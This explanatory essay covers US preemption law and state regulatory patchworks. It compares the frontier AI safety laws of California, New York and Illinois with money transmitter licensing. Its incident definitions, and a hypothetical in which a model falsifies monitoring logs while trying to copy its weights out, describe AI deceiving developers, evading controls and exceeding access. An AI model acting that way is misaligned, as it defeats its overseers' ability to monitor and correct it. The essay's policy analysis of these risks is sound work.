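# What earlier state regulatory patchworks predict about fragmented AI safety law

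## How states and Congress divide the regulation of a national industry

In the United States, both the federal government and the fifty states regulate business. When an industry sells across the country and Congress has not passed a uniform law for it, states write their own, and a national company has to follow the law of each state where it has customers. The resulting set of differing state laws is usually called a patchwork. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models, recently became subject to a patchwork when California, New York and Illinois each passed a safety law for it. Congress has not settled whether to replace those laws.

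States have long set their own rules for insurers and money transmitters (nonbank firms that take customers' money to send to someone else), and more recently for cannabis businesses. The records of these older patchworks offer some evidence about where fragmented AI safety law may lead, including what divergent rules cost firms, how firms get around them, and when Congress overrides them. Interpreting these records requires some constitutional law and a little economics.

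### State power and federal preemption

States can regulate businesses without a grant of authority from the federal government because they hold a general power, called the police power, to govern for the health, safety and welfare of their residents. Congress holds only the powers that the Constitution lists, including the power to regulate commerce among the states. That power reaches almost any national industry, but state law stands until Congress uses it. Rubenstein points out in *Federalism & Algorithms* that federal law can displace state law, but the mere absence of federal law cannot.

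Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". *Federal Preemption* (2023), a Congressional Research Service primer for members of Congress, divides preemption into two types. Preemption is express when Congress writes it into a statute. For example, the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars states from enacting or enforcing any law relating to an airline's rates, routes or services. Preemption is implied when a court infers it from what a federal statute does.

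Courts infer that federal law displaces state law in two situations. In field preemption, federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that it leaves no room for state additions, even harmless ones. Nuclear safety is an example. In conflict preemption, a firm cannot obey both laws at once, or the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. In a 2013 case about generic drugs, federal law barred manufacturers from changing a drug's label, while state injury law in effect required a stronger warning. The Supreme Court held that federal law overrode the state duty. A manufacturer could have obeyed both laws by no longer selling the drug, but the Court does not treat leaving the market as compliance.

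Courts sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' police power unless it made that purpose clear. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently, and since a 2016 decision lower courts have disagreed about whether it still covers express preemption clauses. Courts have little basis for finding implied preemption of state AI laws, because Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute from which they could infer it. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, an essay on the December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, argues that executive action cannot preempt state law without a statute behind it.

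### What Congress may not do: *Murphy*

Congress can override state law, but it cannot give orders to state legislatures. The leading modern case is *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Assn* (2018). New Jersey wanted to authorize sports betting, and the Supreme Court struck down a 1992 federal prohibition on states doing so. The prohibition was defective because it applied only to states, so a bookmaker who opened for business would not have violated it. The Court held that every form of preemption must rest on a federal law that regulates private actors, by restricting them or giving them rights. A bare instruction to a legislature is "commandeering", which the Constitution forbids whether Congress demands a law or prohibits one. The Court reasoned in part that voters should be able to tell which government imposed a rule on them, and that Congress should not be able to pass the cost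 of its programs to the states.

The Court in *Murphy* looked at what a statute does rather than how it is worded. The airline act also reads like an order to states, but the Court approved of it because it gives airlines a federal right to set fares and routes subject only to federal constraints.

Conditional preemption, a federal threat to displace state law unless states meet a set standard by a set date, fits comfortably within this rule. Its legal basis is *Hodel* (1981), a case about surface coal mining that the Supreme Court distinguished in *Murphy*. Congress had regulated the mines itself and let each state choose between running a program that met the federal standards and letting federal officials run one. A state that declined lost its authority to regulate the mines, but the law did not require any state to act.

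A moratorium is a temporary federal bar on state laws or their enforcement, with or without a federal rule in their place. The Center for American Progress (2025), a think tank that opposed the AI moratorium, describes it as a pause in state authority, whereas ordinary preemption replaces state law with federal law. The ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the Senate rejected on July 1, 2025, the subject of Hung (2026), was a moratorium. The draft bill in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) would also run for a fixed term. Under a conditional threat, a state keeps its authority by legislating up to the standard, so the threat tends to produce more state laws and make them more alike. A moratorium removes that incentive, because nothing a state enacts will preserve its authority before the term ends.

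Commentators disagree about whether a moratorium with no federal rule behind it would survive *Murphy*. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, read the case to mean that Congress may not bar state laws in a field unless it creates a federal scheme that regulates private parties in that field. Riggs, in *Moratoria After Murphy*, argues that Congress need only create a federal right, which can be as thin as a right not to be subject to state laws of a given kind passed after a given date. He thinks a moratorium without federal rules would be lawful but a bad idea. The three-year moratorium on internet taxes that Congress passed in 1998 is a precedent of sorts, but Tech Policy Press' *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Overbroad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional* reports that some scholars think *Murphy* would now invalidate even that.

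The opinion partly supports both readings. It describes federal immigration law as conferring a right "to be free from any other registration requirements", which is very close to the right Riggs has in mind. But Congress had written a full set of registration standards for immigration, and the airline act left some federal constraints in place. A bare moratorium would include neither federal standards nor federal constraints. It looks defensible but open to challenge, and a state would have strong reason to sue.

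### What courts may do without Congress

Courts can strike down a state law even when Congress has not acted. The Supreme Court reads the clause that lets Congress regulate interstate commerce as also forbidding states to burden that commerce in certain ways. This implied limit is called the dormant commerce clause. Its core is a ban on protectionism, which means a state may not favor its own businesses by handicapping those of other states.

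Courts apply a looser test to state laws that treat in-state and out-of-state businesses alike. In *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona order that required a grower to pack its Arizona cantaloupes in the state, though packing them elsewhere was more efficient. Under the balancing test named after the case, an even-handed state law is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" in relation to its local benefits.

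The pork industry tried to use that test against California. Proposition 12, a ballot measure, bans the sale in California of whole pork from breeding pigs kept in stalls too small to turn around in. California imports almost all its pork, so farmers elsewhere bear most of the cost. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the producers conceded before the Supreme Court that the law treated Californians and outsiders alike, but argued for an "almost per se" rule against state laws that in practice control business in other states. All nine justices rejected that rule, as *Supreme Court Rejects Challenge to California Law Alleged to Burden Out-of-State Industry* (2023) records.

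The Court split on *Pike*. To win, the producers needed five justices to accept both that they had plausibly alleged a substantial burden and that a court could weigh that burden against the law's moral aims. Only four did. Gorsuch and Thomas rejected both points. Barrett thought the burden was substantial but that courts could not do the weighing, while Sotomayor and Kagan thought courts could do it but that the producers had not plausibly alleged a substantial burden. Six justices were therefore still willing to apply *Pike* balancing, but a state rule can be upheld even if it imposes large costs outside the state.

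A federal court once struck down a New York law on online adult material because website publishers could not tell which visitors were in New York, so obeying the law meant changing the site for everyone. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this premise no longer holds, since firms can now locate their users and switch features off state by state. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* likewise argues that the validity of state internet laws depends partly on whether firms can do this. The R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* takes the other side, arguing that AI is tied to interstate commerce much more closely than pork is and that some state AI laws may therefore be invalid.

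Geolocation is a good answer for rules about what a user in a given state sees, but a weaker one for rules about how a developer trains and tests a model, because the developer does that work once for the whole country. Yet Proposition 12 also regulated production in other states, and it still stands, so a frontier developer challenging a state law would need evidence of a heavy burden and could not rely on the law's out-of-state reach alone. A test of the theory may have to wait. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a commerce clause claim against Colorado's AI Act, but Colorado had already repealed the rules by July 2026, according to Sequeira (2026) in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

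### The economics of one rule or fifty

If courts mostly leave patchworks alone, Congress chooses between state and federal rules, and the arguments there are largely economic. Fu and Phillips-Robins summarize the standard theory, which is that an issue should be decided by the most local government that can manage it and that bears the full effects of its decisions.

Economies of scale favor national regulation. Suppose, hypothetically, that learning and meeting each state's rulebook costs a firm $200,000, however little it sells there. Fifty rulebooks would cost $10 million, while a single national one would cost $200,000. That $10 million is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $5 billion in revenue, but half of revenue for a company with $20 million. A patchwork can therefore protect large incumbents even when they object to it.

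Spillovers between states support the same conclusion. Suppose a state has a tenth of a product's customers and is considering a rule that would raise the product's cost by $100 million nationwide, spread evenly over all buyers. The rule is worth $30 million to the state's residents and nothing to anyone else. The residents would pay only $10 million of the cost, so the legislature would pass the rule for their net gain of $20 million, even though the country as a whole would lose $70 million. Spillovers can also produce too little regulation, because a state that hosts a firm and collects its taxes may tolerate a danger that falls mostly on people elsewhere.

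Differences in local conditions, however, favor letting states set their own rules. Suppose two states have a million residents each, and a safety rule would cost $4 per resident. The rule is worth $8 per resident in the first state, where the hazard is common, but only $1 in the second, where it is rare. If each state decides for itself, only the first adopts the rule, for a net gain of $4 million. If the rule applies to both, the second state loses $3 million and the combined gain falls to $1 million. A uniform rule is then better only if uniformity saves firms more than $3 million.

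The other argument for local rules is that they allow experiments, and it is strongest when nobody yet knows what works. If each approach has a one-in-five chance of working, a single national rule will probably fail, but five states trying independent approaches have about a 67 percent chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.8⁵). This advantage depends on the states trying different approaches rather than copying one bill, and on someone checking the results. A central regulator can also do its job badly. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that critics blame both the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration, each a product of the case for uniformity, for slowing innovation more than safety requires.

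States also react to one another. In a race to the bottom, each state loosens its rules to attract firms or to keep them from leaving for a more lenient state. In a race to the top, states tighten their rules in turn, because voters demand rules as strict as another state's or because strict supervision makes a state's firms more trusted. Firms encourage a race to the bottom through regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging a business, product or transaction so that a more lenient rule or regulator applies.

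The California effect, named for the state's car emission limits, occurs when one state passes a strict rule and companies choose to follow it everywhere because that is cheaper than making two versions of a product. No other state has to pass the rule. The effect depends on a market too large to abandon and a product that is expensive to split into versions. It also depends on what triggers the rule. If the rule applies based on where the customer is, as Proposition 12 does, a firm can't easily escape it by moving. But when a rule applies based on where the firm is located, the firm can relocate to avoid it, and a race to the bottom is more likely.

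### What three older industries can show

Money transmission, insurance and cannabis make useful comparisons because in each, states do most of the licensing, firms want to operate in many states, and state rules have differed long enough to leave a record. Congress left insurance largely to the states by statute, added federal duties to state licensing for money transmitters, and banned cannabis. A pattern that appears in all three industries is therefore less likely to result from one particular federal approach.

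Three hand-picked cases are still a very small sample, and a more serious problem is that they leave out the patchworks Congress ended early. For example, Congress displaced Vermont's labeling law for genetically modified food within a month of its taking effect, before a record of costs and workarounds could develop. Looking only at patchworks that survived makes Congress seem more passive than it is. It may also understate the costs of a patchwork, if the survivors are the ones industry could tolerate. Case histories like these can show that something happens and how, but they can't establish the probability that Congress will override state AI law by a given date.

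The same three questions apply to each industry. The first is how much the differences between state laws add to the cost of compliance. If a firm spends $10 million on fifty state licenses, the patchwork's cost is that amount minus what a single federal license would have cost. Industry estimates, which often come from parties asking for preemption, tend not to subtract the federal cost.

On regulatory arbitrage, we ask whether firms found a lenient state or regulator, what made the move possible, and who bore the risk afterwards. The evidence leans toward scandals because few people investigate workarounds that never failed.

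The last of the three is pressure for preemption, which covers who asked Congress to act, what they offered in return, and whether the threat of federal action changed state behavior without a federal law. Fu and Phillips-Robins find that Congress is most ready to act after conflicting state laws begin to spread but before they become entrenched, when industry fears the growing number of state rules more than any single federal rule. State regulation in all three industries has lasted beyond that period, if it ever occurred, so these industries are better evidence of why Congress stays out than of why it acts.

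## The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois

California passed the first of the three frontier AI laws, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. So does Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. As of early December 2026, only California's law is in effect, but developers will have to comply with all three within a month.

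Under these laws, each large developer writes and publishes its own safety framework, which describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The state can penalize a developer for breaking its framework or misdescribing it. None of the laws requires a model to be approved before release or to reach a set level of safety. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explain this approach as a response to uncertainty. Rules written too early may lock in methods that don't work, while waiting leaves the public exposed. California therefore lets companies design their own precautions and collects evidence for later rules.

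### The shared template

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says the three statutes use the same core template (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Whole passages of the California statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), appear almost word for word in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

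All three laws apply to frontier developers, defined as companies that train an AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any used for later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The revenue threshold spares small developers most of the paperwork, which weakens the objection that a patchwork protects incumbents.

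The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

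In all three states, a large developer's framework must address the same ten topics. They include the capability thresholds at which the developer would consider a model dangerous, the precautions it takes in response, its use of outside evaluators, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Because failing to follow the framework is itself a violation, a developer has some reason to promise little in it. New York partly counters this by requiring the developer to describe its practices "in detail", a phrase that does not appear in the other two statutes.

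When any frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a short transparency report with facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months unless they arrange another schedule.

Finally, every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, which the three laws define in the same way:

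- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit it, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

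In all three states, deception of the developer is the only kind of incident that must be reported before any harm occurs. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that models have already gained unauthorized access to external databases. None of the three states would require a report of such an incident if it injured nobody, fell short of catastrophe and involved no deception of the developer.

### Where the laws differ

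The laws diverge mainly in their deadlines and in what New York and Illinois added to California's version.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but frameworks and audits start in 2028 |
| Agency | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
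| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None | Yes |
| Maximum main penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York's law originally differed more from California's than the table suggests. The legislature passed the original RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, and in March 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced the original text. An earlier State Senate version of the bill had defined large developers as those that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, with at least one model costing over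 $5 million. The amended act instead uses California's $500 million revenue test, and it adopts California's definitions and ten framework topics.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that the final act omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts and lowers the fines. The act also covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, which MultiState thinks may help it withstand legal challenges. This limit probably excludes few frontier models, since developers sell access to them nationwide.

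New York kept its 72-hour deadline, and the amendment added a registration requirement. The amendment also let the new office make rules, including further reporting or publication requirements if it thinks they would help safety and transparency. New York's duties could therefore diverge from California's again without another vote in the legislature. California's definitions of who is covered could also change, because from January 2027 its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether the legislature should update them. If California changed its computing threshold, New York and Illinois would have to amend their own statutes to match.

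New York and Illinois have similar registration rules. A large developer files a disclosure statement that names its owners, offices and contacts, and pays a share of the agency's costs. It may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement. This resembles a license, but neither statute lists grounds for refusing a statement. The penalty for not filing is also small. At $1,000 a day, a developer that failed to file for a full year would owe $365,000 plus unpaid fees. That penalty is less than a tenth of one percent of the revenue threshold for a large developer.

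Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring independent audits, starting in 2028. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), no other US AI law requires them. An earlier version of California's SB 53 included annual audits starting in 2030, a date meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The bill's supporters had dropped the audits by September 2025 to address opposition (California State Assembly, 2025).

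The Illinois General Assembly's act requires large developers to hire an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety and access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. Its report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's framework and disclosure duties, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

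The audit checks compliance, so a developer could pass by faithfully following a weak framework. The act also doesn't require the auditor to test the model itself. It bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, the same arrangement that created conflicts of interest in cannabis testing.

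California and Illinois also protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. If these employees reasonably believe there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, the developer may not stop them from telling the authorities or certain colleagues, or punish them for doing so. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. California's version is stronger in court because an employee who wins can recover attorney's fees, and once the employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Illinois did not copy those provisions, although its general whistleblower statute still applies.

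In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, and only large developers are liable for them. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must report critical safety incidents, but it faces no civil penalty under these statutes if it fails to report them.

### Conflicts, duplicates and differences in strictness

The three frontier AI laws differ, but none forbids what another requires, so a developer can obey all of them. Complaints about a patchwork often miss this distinction and treat every difference between state laws as a conflict. The three laws mostly require developers to publish, report and file things. A conflict could have arisen if one state required a company to publish what another required it to keep secret, but all three laws let developers redact their published documents where necessary to comply with any state or federal law.

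The three laws duplicate some paperwork, though the added burden is modest. A large developer that assesses internal risks every quarter will send summaries to three state agencies, making 12 filings a year instead of the four it would send to a single federal agency. It will also register in two states on different schedules and pay fees in both. But it can use one framework for all three states, because they require the same ten topics. It can also use one transparency report, as long as the report's summaries are in the machine-readable format that Illinois requires.

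Differences in strictness matter more, because a national company will often find it easiest to follow the strictest rule everywhere. A developer has little reason to maintain a brief framework for California and a detailed one for New York. The Illinois audit is even harder to confine to one state, because a frontier developer's safety work serves the whole country and an auditor can't easily examine only the Illinois part. This is the California effect, with Illinois as the strict state. Texas and Florida have no comparable audit requirement, but their residents will be able to read the Illinois audit summaries, and customers everywhere may bear some of the cost.

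The audit requirement is therefore probably the most expensive difference among the three laws. Only part of that expense comes from the patchwork, because developers would still pay for an audit if Congress required one nationally.

### One incident in three states

A hypothetical developer with $2 billion in revenue operates in all three states. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, its engineers discover that a frontier model in use inside the company has been falsifying its monitoring logs while looking for a way to copy its own weights to an outside server. Nobody was testing it for deception. The engineers have good reason to think the behavior materially increases catastrophic risk, so they have facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred. The company's safety committee formally confirms the incident at 3 p.m. on Wednesday.

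| | When the clock starts | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Discovery of the incident | Tuesday, March 16 | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | A determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | Thursday, March 4, 9 a.m., on the cautious reading | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | Facts supporting a reasonable belief | Thursday, March 4, 9 a.m. | Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general |

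The New York State Senate's text gives two starting points for the 72 hours, joined by "or", and doesn't say which controls if they differ. A developer could argue that the period began only when the committee confirmed the incident, which would move the New York deadline to 3 p.m. on Saturday. Illinois's law leaves no room for that argument, and a developer that has to report there by Thursday morning gains little from a later deadline in New York.

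All three states require the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a short, plain statement describing it. Their reporting forms must also cover whether the incident involved internal use of a model, as this one did. The company can write one report with those four items and send it to four recipients. All three states let it file an amended report as it learns more, and exempt the reports from disclosure under their public records laws.

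If the company discovers that the incident also poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states give it 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. None of the statutes names a specific emergency contact, so one call might satisfy all three if the agency has jurisdiction over the danger.

The extra work of reporting to three states instead of one is small for now, but it could grow if each agency sends its own questions. Legal exposure could grow too, since a company that reported to none of the three could face a penalty of up to $1 million in each state for a first violation, or $3 million in all. California gives a company 15 days to investigate before it reports, but New York and Illinois have shorter deadlines. After January 1, 2027, a company that also operates in either state will have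 to tell that state what it suspects before the 15 days are up.

### The interoperability clauses

All three laws anticipate federal regulation. Each has an interoperability clause, which lets a developer satisfy a state duty by complying with a federal standard that the state has recognized as equivalent. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes a procedure that is much the same in each state:

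1. The state agency recognizes a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter.
2. A developer that wants to rely on the federal standard declares this to the agency.
3. The state treats the developer as complying with the corresponding state duties to the extent that it meets the federal standard.
4. If the developer fails to meet the federal standard, it violates state law.

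The last step lets the state keep its power to enforce even though it gives up its own standard. Guidance documents count, so even voluntary federal guidance could qualify. If a developer chose to rely on it, the federal recommendation would become a duty that a state attorney general could enforce.

California and New York limit the clause to incident reporting. Developers would still have to provide frameworks and transparency reports and, in New York, register. New York also requires a developer that relies on a federal standard to send the state a copy of each federal incident report when it sends the original. Under New York's clause, the developer would therefore follow one set of reporting rules but still file each report twice.

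Illinois's clause covers much more, including frameworks and audits, but it is harder to trigger. The federal standard must have equivalent or stricter incident reporting, address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Illinois act, and require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. If Congress only required developers to report dangerous incidents within 48 hours, California and New York could recognize the federal rule, but Illinois could not, however strict the reporting requirement was.

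State officials decide what counts as equivalent. Under the California and New York statutes, the agency "may" recognize a federal standard but doesn't have to, so a developer can't count on relief even if a suitable standard appears. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so the clauses have had little to apply to so far.

Morrison Foerster argues that the interoperability clauses make courts less likely to find the state laws impliedly preempted by a future federal statute, because they let regulators ease overlapping burdens. That seems right where the concern is that state duties obstruct a federal program. But the clauses can't save a state law that Congress expressly preempts or suspends through a moratorium.

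The clauses also apply only between a state and the federal government. None lets a developer satisfy Illinois by complying with New York's law, even though the two states' incident rules are nearly identical. The states have so far not adopted reciprocity, in which one state accepts another's approval in place of its own. Reciprocity would remove some of the duplication without any action by Congress.

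### California's next steps

California returned to the question of outside checks on September 9, 2026, when Newsom signed two bills on the subject. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the one on independent verification organizations, which are auditors the state has designated as having demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. By January 1, 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must set designation criteria, application requirements, and procedures for suspending or removing an organization. The criteria must address technical expertise, conflicts of interest, and the organizations' independence from the companies they assess.

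SB 813 does not require developers to hire one of these organizations, but it gives them a possible reason to do so. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence. CIO Dive reports that the companion bill, listed in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

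California will thus have a system for vetting auditors but won't require developers to use them, while Illinois will require audits without having such a system. A developer could combine the two by hiring a California-designated organization for its Illinois audit and citing the designation as evidence of competence. SB 813 also requires the agency to accept, where practicable, audits prepared for substantially similar requirements elsewhere. But Illinois does not have to give weight to a California designation, and California's criteria may not be ready when the first Illinois audits begin.

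Nine days after signing the bills, Newsom issued an executive order directing the Government Operations Agency to speed up both laws. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order followed alarm over rogue AI incidents and revived parts of a bill Newsom had vetoed in 2024, including a "kill switch" for dangerous models. Mills (2026) writes in *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline* that the order, Executive Order N-9-26, also asked for recommendations on placing verification organizations inside AI companies.

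California released its recommendations on November 18. According to the announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state should set baseline safety standards itself and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Under the recommendations, companies would report more kinds of safety incidents and prepare verified plans for shutting down their models. The state would be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

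These are proposals, and SB 53 has not changed. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so their adoption will depend largely on the next governor and the legislature. If California adopted the main recommendations, it would move from holding developers to their own promises to prescribing what they must do, and its law would no longer fit the common template. Differences between state laws would also create more work for developers. Sending the same report to another agency takes a few hours, but a second set of mandatory tests could take weeks of engineering.

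A shutdown order would also be harder to confine to one state than a reporting rule. If California ordered a developer to block access for users in the state, people elsewhere could keep using the model. If it ordered the developer to stop running the model altogether, customers in the other 49 states would also lose access, because of a decision by officials they did not elect. They might also be safer, since a model dangerous enough to justify the order would probably endanger people outside California too.

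## Money transmitter licensing

Frontier AI developers will have three state safety laws to follow in 2027, but a payments company that operates nationwide already needs licenses from 49 states. As of August 2024, Montana was the only state that did not license money transmitters, according to the law firm Cooley's alert *US States Adopt Model Money Transmission Act, but Harmonization Remains Elusive* (2024). The District of Columbia and US territories such as Puerto Rico and Guam also issue licenses.

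Money transmission is older than most of the state laws that license it. Scott (2020) recounts in *Telegraphs, Steamships, and Virtual Currency* that Western Union began sending money by telegraph in 1871. A customer paid at one office, an operator wired a message to another, and the recipient gave a password there to collect the money. PayPal and Cash App provide much the same service through a phone. All these companies hold other people's money for a while. They aren't banks, so federal deposit insurance does not cover their failure, and customers could lose whatever has not yet been paid out. State licensing is meant to guard against that loss and against money laundering.

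Federal law adds its own duties, notably under the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires financial companies to check customers' identities and report suspicious activity. But Congress has never created a general federal license for money transmitters.

A payments company needs a license in every state where it has customers, even if it has no office there, so it can't avoid a strict state's rules by moving its headquarters. Wisconsin used to exempt companies with no physical presence in the state, but ended that exemption on January 1, 2025.

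### What a license requires

A company applying for a license names its owners and officers and often has to provide information about their backgrounds. Licensees renew every year or two. States also typically impose some combination of four requirements.

The first is a minimum net worth, meaning assets minus debts, which helps the company absorb losses. The minimums used to vary widely. Scott found that in 2020 Alabama required $5,000, while Arizona required $100,000 for a company's main office and another $50,000 for other locations.

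Most states also require a surety bond or similar security. If the company fails to meet its obligations, the insurer that issued the bond pays claims up to a fixed amount and can then try to recover the money from the company.

Permissible investments are safe assets that a licensee must hold in an amount at least equal to what it owes. If customers have paid in $40 million that recipients have not yet collected, the licensee needs at least $40 million in assets such as cash and Treasury securities. States differ on which assets qualify, and Connecticut, for example, accepts gold.

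State examiners review a licensee's finances, management and controls against money laundering. Most licensees are examined every year, either by one state or by a team from several.

A company can meet some of these requirements once for the whole country. The same net worth counts in every state, and so does the same pool of permissible investments if every state accepts all the assets in it. But bonds, fees, applications and separate examinations add up across states. If each of the 49 states required a $500,000 bond and an insurer charged 1 percent a year, the company would need $24.5 million in bonds and pay $245,000 a year for them.

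### The federal crime of operating without a state license

Congress has strengthened these state laws with a federal criminal penalty. Under 18 U.S.C. 1960, *Prohibition of unlicensed money transmitting businesses* (2022), anyone who knowingly runs or owns an unlicensed money transmitting business faces up to five years in prison. A business counts as unlicensed if it lacks a license in a state that punishes the omission as a misdemeanor or felony, even if the owner didn't know the state required one.

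A prosecutor must prove that the defendant knew they were running the business, but not that they knew it needed a license. A founder who is licensed in 48 states but accepts customers in 49 could therefore commit a federal crime by overlooking the last license. *One-hour Money Laundering*, a law journal article, compares the statute to the federal ban on illegal gambling businesses, which also makes a violation of state law a federal crime. According to the article, this technique raises difficult questions, such as where prosecutors may bring a case and whether the statute applies to transmitters abroad.

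In effect, each state legislature helps decide what conduct a federal felony covers. The statute also makes it dangerous for a startup to launch before applying for licenses.

### What the licenses cost

The main public estimate of state licensing costs comes from *Financial Technology* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits and investigations for Congress. Stakeholders told GAO that a full set of state licenses generally costs a fintech payments company or lender, which offers its services mainly through apps and websites, between $1 million and $30 million, including legal fees, state bonds and direct regulatory costs.

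An investment firm said that one of its startups had spent half of its venture capital on state licenses. A U.S.-based payments technology company said it operated only abroad because state licensing was too expensive. Staff of a state regulators' association said that as many as 30 state regulators might examine the same company in a year if the states did not coordinate.

These figures deserve some caution. They come from interviews, and GAO later attributed the $1 million to $30 million range to the companies, which had an interest in cheaper licensing. The range combines payments companies with lenders, whose licenses differ. It also includes "state bonds", and a company that counted the face value of its bonds would report a far higher figure than one that counted only the premiums. In the example above, the face value is $24.5 million and the premiums are $245,000.

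The range also covers the total cost of licensing, not just the part caused by the patchwork, and it excludes any savings since 2018, when most states had not yet updated their laws. The interviews make it plausible that national licensing costs at least $1 million, but they don't show how much of that a single federal license would save.

State regulators told GAO that their system also has benefits because they understand local markets, coach startups before they apply, and respond quickly to complaints. One regulator said it investigated hundreds of complaints a month and often resolved them faster than its federal counterparts. Staff at the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau answered that they handled thousands a month. Neither account shows whether customers are safer with 49 regulators than with one.

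### Who bears the cost

Licensing is a fixed cost, so it is heaviest for small companies relative to their size. PayPal reported processing more than 6 billion payments in 2016, worth over $354 billion. If it had paid the top estimate of $30 million that year, licensing would have cost it about half a cent per payment, or less than a cent for every $100 sent. A startup that moved $50 million in its first year and paid the bottom estimate of $1 million would have spent $2 for every $100.

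The timing also hurts startups. A traditional business could open in one state, get one license and add others as it grew. An online company usually wants customers everywhere from the start, so it needs nearly all its licenses before it has much revenue. Its investors cover the initial expense, and customers may later pay higher fees if that expense keeps out competitors. Interviews with existing companies can't show how many others never started.

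States now license more than 700 money transmitters, so companies can enter the market, but that number includes companies that serve only a few states. Money transmitter laws generally have no equivalent of the $500 million revenue threshold in the frontier AI laws, so a startup with ten employees needs the same licenses as PayPal if it offers the same service in the same states.

### How startups avoid getting their own licenses

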